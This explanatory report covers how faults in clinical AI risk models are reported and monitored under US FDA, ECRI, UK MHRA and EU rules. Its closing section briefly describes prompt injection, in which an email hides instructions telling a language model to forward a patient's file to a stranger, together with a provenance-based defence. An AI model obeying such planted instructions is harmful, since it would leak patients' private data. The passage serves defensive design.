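A wrong prediction often causes no injury that anyone can see. If a man went without a statin because of the QRISK2 fault and had a heart attack eight years later, nobody would have reason to blame the calculator, because many people with correct scores have heart attacks too.

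Even when harm follows quickly, someone has to connect it with the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes underreporting of ordinary devices to staff often failing to make that connection, not knowing how to report, and working in a culture of not reporting. Staff could easily blame Ruth's late antibiotics on a busy emergency department. Doctors who recognise that a model is useless may just ignore it. Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage tool that doesn't help anyone, which neither the doctors nor the manufacturer would have a clear reason to report.

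Many models fall outside the FDA's reporting system. The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in healthcare, as Price notes, and it has several times revised its view of which decision-support software counts as a device, most recently in 2026. If a model is not a regulated device, nobody has to report its faults to the FDA. Some hospitals also build their own models. Mayo Clinic built Control Tower itself, so there was no outside manufacturer to report the missing troponin results.

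Faults that appear only across many patients are the hardest to report, because the reporting system handles one case at a time. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single patient's case would reveal the poor calibration.

The liver score's fault would have been even harder to report on the form. The fault was in how the score differed between a patient with cancer and the same patient without it. A specialist who discovered this by testing invented patients would have had no event date or injured person to enter.

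One anonymous report in the Australian analysis did describe a pattern. It claimed that insulin-dosing software was lowering blood sugar twice as fast as at other hospitals, and linked this to patients who needed breathing tubes and to one death. Such a comparison could expose a faulty model, but the report gave no details of specific events, and the manufacturer could not confirm them.

The codes for device problems don't help much either. In FDA counts for April to August 2026, 15,295 reports were coded as having no appropriate code available, more than the 11,850 coded as a computer software problem. A wrong risk score would most naturally be coded as an incorrect or imprecise result or reading, but that code appeared in 156,996 reports. A few reports about a sepsis model would be very hard to notice among them.

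To help reporting capture patterns, Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on any substantial change in a model's training data or in how hospitals use the model. Manufacturers would also compare predictions for pairs of similar patients to find cases where a medically unimportant difference changed the result. These comparisons resemble directional tests and could reveal faults that no individual report would. The proposal is less likely to catch faults at a particular hospital, because manufacturers can report only the changes they know about, and a hospital might not think to mention that it had changed a laboratory code.

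### Why report counts give no error rate

The number of reports about a model depends on four things:

reports = scores × share that are wrong × share of those that staff notice × share of those that someone reports

MAUDE supplies only the left-hand side. In this invented example, a hospital chain compares two models by their reports.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
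| Share that are wrong | 0.1% | 5% |
| Wrong scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrong scores that staff notice | 10% | 1% |
| Share of noticed errors that someone reports | 20% | 10% |
| Reports | 20 | 1 |

Model B is wrong 50 times as often as the other model but has a twentieth as many incident reports, so a hospital chain that chose the model with fewer reports would choose the worse one.

The same problem affects comparisons of one product over time. Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25 after its makers added AI. If surgeons' use of it grew by the same factor, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Lawsuits and news coverage can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about a single incident. The increase is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but without the number of operations it can't show that AI made the product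 less safe.

A large number of reports may reflect a manufacturer's diligence. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products that dominate their data might have unusually diligent manufacturers. Some reports on the glucose monitor described user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

A small number of reports is equally hard to interpret. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff follow patients' readings remotely, had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Ren and colleagues found that 826 of 903 AI devices had no entry in either MAUDE or the European notices. Some presumably work well, while others may have unrecognised faults or few users.

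Reports are more useful for discovering that a type of fault exists. One detailed account of a sepsis model receiving the wrong patient's blood results would be enough for other hospitals to check their own connections for the same fault. For that purpose, a good description of the fault matters more than the number of reports.

### Confidential reporting

A hospital may describe a fault more openly in a confidential report than in a public one. ECRI has run a free, confidential Problem Reporting Network for medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended the network to errors by AI tools. Health systems and clinicians can report a suspected wrong output even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. The network covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so they can also report faults in models that aren't regulated as devices.

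ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate each submission and tell the person who sent it what they found. This feedback gives hospitals a practical reason to report, which a public database does not. If ECRI finds a risk, it issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators, with advice on how to reduce the risk. It also uses the submissions for its yearly lists of leading hazards.

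ECRI can't make anyone report, and its announcement didn't say how many reports of AI errors the network had received. ECRI acknowledged that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs. A voluntary network can't fill that gap, because it has the same unknowns as MAUDE. Even with a report, ECRI's engineers would need the hospital's stored inputs to find a mapping fault, and they might need the vendor to explain how the model uses those inputs.

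Patient safety organisations collect reports on a wider range of events. A 2005 federal law created them so that hospitals could share accounts of errors and near misses, and it keeps most of this material confidential and out of court. The organisation that ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has collected more than 8 million reports.

| Route | Who reports | What it covers | What the public can read |
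|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's MAUDE | Mostly manufacturers, which have a legal duty | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving regulated devices | Individual reports, without patients' identities or trade secrets |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Health systems and clinicians, voluntarily | Suspected faults in medical technology, including AI tools and near misses | Hazard reports and lists of leading hazards |
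| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals and clinicians, voluntarily | Safety events of any kind, including near misses | General findings that don't identify hospitals, staff or patients |

A patient safety organisation might notice that several hospitals had described late treatment after a low sepsis score, even if none of them had blamed the model. To do so, it would have to search reports that staff wrote for other reasons, and many of those reports would not mention the software. Because the organisation's files are confidential, outside researchers can't reanalyse them and correct one another's counts, as they can with MAUDE reports.

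Neither confidential route replaces a hospital's legal duties, and ECRI asks hospitals to also file any required state and federal reports. The two routes could be most useful for faults that data teams find before anyone gets hurt. For example, a team that discovers a renamed laboratory code can describe the code, the affected input and the change in scores, which is far more than a nurse could know from a single odd alert. If two hospitals with the same vendor sent ECRI such accounts, ECRI's engineers could ask the vendor to check for the fault at every other customer.

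## FDA surveillance after a device is on the market

ECRI can ask a vendor to look for a fault but can't require it to. The FDA has more power, but only over models that are legally medical devices. Many clinical prediction models are not, and in January 2026 the FDA decided to regulate fewer prediction models.

### Which prediction models are devices

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device, including electronic patient records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It also took out decision-support software that meets four criteria. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the subject, exempt software must:

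- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments
- work from medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results
- give a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement
- let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more prone to automation bias.

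In its 2022 guidance, the FDA stated that any score for the risk of a specific disease failed the third criterion. It has since deleted that statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion, so the FDA could resume enforcement at any time. National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

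Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the change doesn't exempt every risk score. The FDA's examples show that urgency matters a great deal.

| What the software predicts | Does the FDA intend to enforce its device rules? |
|---|---|
| A future cardiovascular event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No |
| The same event within the next 24 hours | Yes |
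| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | No |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements | Yes |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alarm to staff | Yes |
| Deterioration, from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Yes |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from daily readings | Yes |

The FDA treats the parts of a product as separate functions, so Ruth's sepsis alert is a device even though the record system containing it is not. A deterioration score that uses vital signs from occasional checks might meet the first criterion for exemption, but it would fail the fourth if staff are supposed to act on it immediately.

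A model can meet the definition of a device without the FDA having reviewed it. The guidance isn't legally binding, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model years before the FDA created a category for sepsis software in 2024.

Scores that are exempt from FDA regulation can also go wrong for years without anyone noticing. A ten-year risk calculator like QRISK2 would probably be exempt, because its prediction isn't urgent and its inputs are ordinary medical information. The FDA still recommends that exempt software show clinicians any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This would help them notice a blank weight, but not a diagnosis lost in mapping.

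### Complaints and recalls

Every device manufacturer must have a system for handling complaints. In February 2026, the FDA's quality system rule adopted the international standard ISO 13485, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The standard also covers monitoring user feedback, controlling faulty products and making improvements.

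If Ruth's doctor tells the manufacturer that her score ignored an abnormal lactate result, the manufacturer has to assess the complaint, but an error that nobody notices produces no complaint. The feedback requirement could uncover more problems, because a manufacturer can also look for them in its own data. The device maker Olympus told the FDA that manufacturers already analyse device logs, according to Regulatory Focus' *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. But the manufacturer decides what to look for, and a log of scores may not reveal that a hospital has linked the wrong laboratory code. Complaint handling and feedback are also among the most common problems inspectors have recorded under the new rule.

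A recall removes a device from use or corrects it, and for software the correction may be a new version. A recall happens after somebody finds a fault, so recalls give some idea of how often and how soon faults are found.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to an implausible output. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 after more than three years.

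The early recalls suggest that ordinary use reveals some faults that testing before sale missed. The total of 182 may overstate the number of separate faults, because Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall with a device. A single fault in software shared by five devices could count five times.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possibility is that their products have more users, who find more of the faults.

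A newer study by Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Of the 26 devices with reports of wrong or unexpected output, 10 were recalled. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching incident report or European safety notice. The manufacturers may have found those faults through their own tests, or through complaints they did not have to report. The researchers' search by product name could also have missed some reports.

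Most of these recalls probably reveal little about prediction models. Products that combined software with hardware accounted for 29 of the 43. Their recall rate was 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for standalone software. Standalone software may have a lower rate because it has fewer faults, or because its faults are harder to notice than hardware faults such as a broken scanner.

### Ordered studies and conditions on a type of device

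The FDA can order a manufacturer to study certain moderate-risk and high-risk devices after they go on the market, for example if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Such a study could reveal implausible outputs that nobody has reported, such as a sepsis model giving low scores to patients with a particular disease, because the manufacturer has to collect new data.

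Whether a study ordered by the FDA detects implausible outputs depends on what the FDA asks the manufacturer to measure. The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma could pass a study that compared predicted with actual deaths. The FDA also needs a reason to order the study, and a fault can't be that reason until someone notices it.

The FDA can instead attach conditions to a whole type of device when it classifies that type. Besides its controls on input quality, the 2024 order for sepsis software requires manufacturers to monitor performance after sale. This is more promising than complaint handling because manufacturers must monitor even when no one suspects a fault. But the requirement applies only to products the FDA has authorised as that type of device, and it doesn't guarantee that manufacturers will receive the inputs they would need to recognise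 a mapping fault.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a significant change to a device. Since 2022, federal law has allowed it to include a predetermined change control plan in its application, according to the Congressional Research Service. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. It can't use the plan to add a new medical purpose or let the model learn without limits.

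*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such a plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The retrained model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data and checked that it did no worse than the original in any chosen subgroup.

These tests could catch a fault that an update introduces, but they aren't used to find faults in a model that hasn't changed. They also cover only what the manufacturer has chosen to measure, so an update that reversed the effect of cancer on predicted survival could still meet a target for overall accuracy. Manufacturers could catch many such faults by including directional tests in the plan.

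Few devices have a plan at all. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had one, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers also checked how many of the plans publicly reported the elements that the FDA recommends:

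| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Method for making and testing them | 83% |
| How the manufacturer will notify users | 74% |
| Assessment of the effects | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a missed opportunity, since a plan lets manufacturers improve their devices sooner. For hospitals, it matters more how they are notified of changes. Among plans that described notification, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, while only 33% included an on-screen notice and 30% a direct message. A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions might not know that its model has changed. If its alert rate then jumps, it could spend weeks looking for a local cause.

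### Why clearance leaves so much to later checks

Checks after sale matter because most AI devices reach hospitals with little evidence that they help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched PubMed and a US trial registry for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients first and then follow them over time. Twelve had posted results, and three had studies that evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

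The usual route to market, 510(k), explains much of this. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but generally doesn't need a trial showing that patients do better. A series of devices can therefore reach the market, each by comparison with the one before, without any of them having had such a trial. More than 96% of AI devices take this route, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

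The figure of three doesn't mean the other devices are unsafe. About 78% of the 1,357 are for radiology, and only a very large trial could show that software for measuring a tumour changes death rates. The search could also have missed trials not registered in the United States. Still, for nearly all these devices, any evidence about patient outcomes will have to come from hospitals already using them.

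### The dispute over who should monitor

In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect drift in their inputs and outputs. It received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive.

Patients wanted stronger reporting and more openness. Andrea Downing, who leads the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, argued that the usual measures miss much of the burden of a faulty device, such as extra appointments, delayed care and distress when an output contradicts what patients know about their own bodies. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI plays a part in their care and when a model has been updated. Patients helped to uncover the two Covid errors, which supports their case.

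Hospitals agreed that the devices need monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association argued that vendors are responsible for the tools they sell, and that hospitals often can't see inside a model well enough to find its flaws. Many rural hospitals also lack the staff to monitor models. The association asked for standards for what vendors should measure, when they should investigate further and what they should communicate to users. It also wanted incident reports to include a field for mismatches between a model's training data and the patients it now scores.

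In the same letter, the association asked the FDA not to apply any monitoring standards to exempt decision-support software. It argued that such tools often address a short-term problem, so extra requirements could delay a tool that a hospital needs for only six months. This argument is fair for temporary tools, but a risk calculator can stay in use for a decade.

Device makers wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. AdvaMed, their largest trade group, argued that these rules already require manufacturers to validate their designs and watch for problems after sale. It warned that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation, and said that no single monitoring method suits every device. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. It wanted special requirements only for cases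 such as models that keep learning from new data.

The argument about locked models is weak. The mammography system that tripled its recall rate had not changed, and neither had Mayo Clinic's model when troponin results stopped reaching it. A locked model can't adapt to a new laboratory code, so it arguably needs closer monitoring. AdvaMed is right that methods must differ between devices, but *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. A manufacturer can therefore follow the existing reporting rules without telling the FDA about drift.

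Neither hospitals nor manufacturers could check devices on the market alone, because each lacks information that the other has. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic revalidation that would not reveal the code to hospitals or patients' data to manufacturers. It also proposes monitoring the real outputs of devices whose design makes those outputs unpredictable.

It isn't clear that the FDA could require continuous monitoring of every AI device. Congress ordered the agency to report on this within 90 days of the law that funds it for 2026, and to identify any new powers it needs. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2025 that discusses plans for detecting drift after a device is sold, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finish its guidance on AI devices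 over the coming year. Final guidance would still be only a recommendation.

### The ECRI contract

ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had told a conference in November that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to measure how devices perform over time in clinical settings (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

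*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group, which ECRI will recruit until March 2027. ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, looking for drift and for errors in how hospitals connected the devices to their other systems. It will publish the results in interactive dashboards and evaluation reports.

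The surveillance system does not exist yet. In November, Schabacker gave no timetable and named no hospitals. If data collection begins when recruitment ends, a full year of data won't be available until about March 2028.

The system's usefulness for finding implausible outputs will depend on what data hospitals send. Accuracy figures alone would have the same blind spots as other outcome monitoring. If hospitals also sent alert rates and the share of patients missing each input, ECRI could spot a hospital where a laboratory result had stopped reaching the model. Comparing hospitals could also reveal a fault present since launch.

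Hospitals without their own data teams will find it harder to join, and faults are more likely to go unnoticed there. The contract is for AI-enabled medical devices, so it may not cover risk scores that fall outside the FDA's device rules. If the dashboard showed a fault, the FDA would still have to use one of its existing powers to get the model fixed, though it would no longer have to wait for a complaint.

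### The FDA's research on drift and unusual patients

FDA scientists are working on tools that such a system could use. The FDA lists three projects: detecting out-of-distribution inputs (patients unlike those in the training data), monitoring drift and performance, and evaluating models across several hospitals. The monitoring project is meant to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs and explain why its performance varies. The FDA intends the tools for hospitals and manufacturers, but neither has to use them.

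The third project uses federated evaluation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients and shares only the results, so patient records never leave the hospital. This would make it much easier to find errors that affect a small group of patients at every hospital.

Suppose 20 hospitals each treat five patients a month with a certain disease. A model gives these patients a 10% risk of death, but the true risk is 20%. At one hospital, the model would predict 0.5 deaths a month, but one would occur on average, so the hospital's z-score would take about 17 months to pass 3. Across all 20 hospitals, the model would predict 10 deaths a month, but about 20 would occur, and the combined z-score would pass 3 in the first month.

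Pooling delays detection when only one hospital has a fault. If one of the 20 had the problem, the combined excess would be half a death a month, and the z-score would take 27 years to reach 3. Analyzing that hospital separately would cut the wait to 17 months. If the cause were a lost laboratory code, a daily chart of missing inputs could reveal it the same evening.

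## Surveillance in the United Kingdom and the European Union

*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) require manufacturers in Great Britain to look for patterns across all the hospitals that use their devices. The regulations came into force on 16 June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations*. They apply to software only if it is legally a medical device and the manufacturer put it on the market or into service on or after that date. Older products stay under the previous rules, and Northern Ireland follows EU law.

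### What a manufacturer must do about a wrong output

Each manufacturer must have a surveillance plan that sets out how it will collect complaints and incident reports, at what thresholds it will reassess the device's risks, and which statistical method it will use to detect a rise in incidents.

Suppose Ruth is in an English hospital, and a software update stops the hospital's sepsis model from reading her lactate results. Her score stays low, so her antibiotics come late and she spends extra days in hospital. A longer stay counts as a serious deterioration in health, so the manufacturer must report the incident to the MHRA within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if a patient dies or if the company's risk analysis had not anticipated the harm, and two days for a serious threat to public health. US manufacturers have 30 days for most reports.

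The harm to Ruth is indirect because the software only influenced her doctor. MHRA guidance reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents* describes indirect harm as the most likely kind for medical software. Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, the company must also report a fault that could have caused serious harm but didn't, for instance because a nurse noticed the missing lactate in time.

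Some prediction faults do not fit the legal definition of an incident well. The definition includes malfunctions, such as the lost lactate results, and cases in which a diagnostic device's erroneous result informs treatment. Poor calibration is harder to report because one patient's outcome rarely shows that a predicted risk was erroneous.

After reporting an incident, the manufacturer must investigate, correct the fault and send users a safety notice. The MHRA does not accept a read receipt as proof that users have acted on the notice. It can also overrule a manufacturer's decision that an incident was not serious.

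The regulations also require regular reports even if nothing has gone wrong. Manufacturers must update a safety report every year for most higher-risk devices and every two years for devices in the middle class, IIa. The report must estimate how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. These figures would help to turn a count of incidents into a rate, which is impossible with US device reports alone, but the report goes to the body that certified the device and not to the public. For the lowest class, manufacturers need only a simpler report every three years, without the usage estimates.

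### Yellow Card reports

Manufacturers have the duty to report, but they may not know about a fault at one hospital. Clinicians and patients can report it to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA then notifies the manufacturer, which has to assess whether the incident was serious.

The scheme also covers incidents that are not obvious software failures. The NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for software as a medical device* gives the example of a woman who enters a wrong value into a contraception app, relies on the result and becomes pregnant. A hospital data team could likewise report that a renamed laboratory code had stopped results from reaching a model.

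Few people seem to use the scheme to report AI faults. At a workshop in March 2025, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), participants suggested that many health professionals don't know they can. The MHRA had received few reports about AI devices by any route. Participants thought this could mean that the devices worked well, that people didn't know what to report, or that faults were hard to detect. They also suggested that manufacturers may fear that reporting a fault looks like admitting wrongdoing.

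### Hazard logs and safety officers

Two NHS standards require organisations to anticipate faults in health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the systems. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in risk management, and keep a hazard log. The log lists what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient and what the organisation has done to prevent it.

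For a heart-risk calculator, one entry in the hazard log might be "the software does not recognise a diagnosis code, so the calculated risk is too low and the patient goes without a statin". The control could be to test every code before each release, which might have caught the QRISK2 fault. If a wrong output reveals a new hazard, the safety officer should have it added to the log, reassess the risk and decide whether the existing controls are enough.

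Unlike device law, the standards probably also cover software that is not a medical device, according to *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024) from IPEM, the professional body for medical physicists and engineers. The standards are mandatory in England, but the law specifies no powers to enforce them. A hospital could therefore keep a poor hazard log for years without penalty.

### Scores that public bodies run

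A hospital that builds its own model can avoid most device requirements through the health institution exemption. Under the MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, the institution must use the device on its own premises or close by and must not transfer it to another legal entity. An NHS trust that gave its sepsis model to a neighbouring trust, even for free, would have to meet the same rules as a company.

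In law, the exemption covers only in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests. The MHRA also applies it to software because hospitals have long relied on the exemption, and intends to put this into legislation.

It is unclear whether organ allocation scores count as medical devices, which depends on their intended purpose. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* traces the organisation's allocation service to government directions from 2005. Its scores affect treatment by ranking patients for a scarce organ, not by advising a doctor on one patient's care.

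If the scores are devices, the exemption does not clearly apply to them. Government bodies that support patient care can count as health institutions, but the patients are in transplant centres that belong to other legal entities. The MHRA leaves each body to judge whether it qualifies as a health institution.

The MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines*, which are not legally binding, recommend regular performance reviews for exempt devices. After an incident, the institution should consider changing the device, suspending its use or reviewing past results, and it should report every adverse incident through Yellow Card. Reviewing past results would be especially useful for an allocation score, because it could show which patients had missed an offer.

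NHS Blood and Transplant's advisory groups review allocation policies at least once a year, and a separate group approves changes on behalf of the board. Such internal review identified the liver score's problem with cancer patients, but slowly.

### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is an MHRA programme in which the regulator and manufacturers test products together to find where existing rules fit AI badly. Its pilot, which ended in March 2025, included FAMOS, a monitoring dashboard made by the company Newton's Tree. The dashboard tracks the quality of an AI system's inputs, its outputs over time, and how often clinicians agree with it.

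The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives interim results for chest X-ray software in Leeds and Glasgow. The outputs did not affect patients' care. A dashboard displayed data with little delay and showed that Glasgow's images fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. A manufacturer could use such a finding to check whether its model works equally well at each hospital.

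Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The MHRA interprets the rise as possible automation bias. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or in the early morning. Three of the four Leeds readers had over ten years' experience, and all the Leeds sessions took place during office hours.

This is weak evidence of automation bias. The MHRA acknowledges that, with four readers at each site, one person could account for much of the trend. The Glasgow readers might also have learned when the AI was reliable. Agreement alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show who was right. The results include no example of the dashboard detecting a faulty model, so they support using it to display trends more than to find faults.

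Participants in the March 2025 workshop had trouble deciding when a trend should lead to action. One suggestion was to set a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. Some also worried that having to report every erroneous result would overwhelm the MHRA. The regulations require manufacturers to report individual incidents only if they are serious, including those that might have led to serious harm.

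The second phase ran until March 2026 and found a more basic problem. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), surveillance rules assume that performance changes are discrete and detectable, but some AI systems change continuously and in ways that are hard to detect.

The second phase also found that a change can be statistically significant without mattering clinically, or the reverse. If a model scores a million patients a year and its alert rate rises from 6% to 6.1%, the rise is more than four standard deviations, but few doctors would notice it. If a tool for a rare disease is used on 50 patients with the disease in a year and the share it detects falls from 90% to 80%, it misses twice as many patients. Yet the fall is only 2.4 standard deviations, so a control chart with the usual limits would not signal. Rotalinti and colleagues, whose expert group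 the MHRA hosted, propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact, which would help to separate these cases.

Human review may also weaken as staff come to trust a reliable product. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing outputs and how much they edit them. For a sepsis alert, the equivalent might be the time between opening an alert and dismissing it, though a doctor who already knows the patient might also dismiss it quickly.

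Monitoring could become a condition for updating a model. Participants in a February 2026 workshop, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, thought a predetermined change control plan should exclude any change that the manufacturer can't monitor adequately. They also wanted a way to assess the combined effect of many small updates, which could be harmful even if each update is harmless. Nobody has yet defined the minimum monitoring required.

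Britain has no formal legal provision for such plans yet. In May, the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations that would add one for all but the lowest-risk devices. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027.

### The EU's two sets of duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, imposes similar duties, including a surveillance plan and the same 2-, 10- and 15-day limits for reporting serious incidents. It puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so manufacturers of most prediction models must update a safety report at least every two years. In Great Britain, much of this software is still in the lowest class.

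The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The manufacturer must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and can make this part of its device surveillance plan. Hospitals must monitor the system according to its instructions, tell the manufacturer about serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs could help to trace a mapping fault if they include the model's inputs.

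For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a model against an ethnic group. Injuries are reported through the medical device system, so one injury doesn't require two reports.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the applicable date.

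### Whether trend reports expose software faults

Britain and the EU require manufacturers to submit trend reports, which have no direct counterpart among US device reports. In the EU, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. In Britain, trend reports also cover serious incidents, even if the manufacturer has already reported them individually.

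Suppose 40 hospitals use a sepsis model and together normally send the manufacturer 10 complaints a month about surprisingly low scores. If complaints vary only by chance, the usual three-standard-deviation limit is about 19. After an update, 22 complaints arrive in a month. The average hospital has gone from one complaint every four months to about one every two, which its staff would hardly notice. No patient was harmed, so there may be no individual incident to report. The manufacturer can still see that the complaint rate has changed and, if it judges the added risk to be significant, must report the trend and investigate.

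Pooling complaints could reveal a pattern that no single report would show, but only if staff notice enough of the wrong scores to complain. It can also hide a fault at a single hospital. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and estimates how many incidents to expect, so too high an estimate could hide a real rise.

There appears to be no published case of a trend report exposing a fault in prediction software. The MHRA's examples of reportable trends include false results from diagnostic tests, infusion pumps that deliver too much fluid, and strokes in patients with a particular stent, but none involves a risk score. The British regulations don't require anyone to publish trend reports, so one could have exposed such a fault without other hospitals or researchers knowing.

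## What monitoring of general-purpose AI could borrow

Ruth's sepsis model turns a fixed list of inputs into one number, and within days her hospital knows whether she had sepsis. Suppose her doctor also asks a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to summarise her record, suggest an antibiotic dose and draft a letter to her family. This model accepts almost any question and answers in free text, and its answer may change if the doctor asks again. Nobody will record an outcome that shows whether the letter was right.

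These differences remove much of what the clinical checks rely on. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's view that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test with the usual representative sample. Checks based on domain knowledge are less affected, because a doctor can still say that a dose is ten times too high, or that a blood thinner makes a head injury more dangerous, without waiting to see what happens to the patient.

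### Rules for structured outputs and tool calls

Plausibility rules check structured fields, which free text lacks. But language models also fill in forms and operate other software, where the rules work almost unchanged. If a model orders an antibiotic for a patient, it sends the pharmacy system a tool call, a structured request naming the drug, dose, unit and patient's weight. Software can check that the dose is in milligrams and suits the patient's weight, and that the weight is close to last month's. If the order breaks a rule, a pharmacist can review it.

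Tool calls also need a check on where each value came from, which laboratories seldom do. An email, for instance, can contain hidden instructions to forward a patient's file to a stranger. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that tracks the source of each piece of data and applies written rules before each tool call. On a standard set of tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The rules reduced the number of tasks completed, much as a laboratory's checks hold up some correct results.

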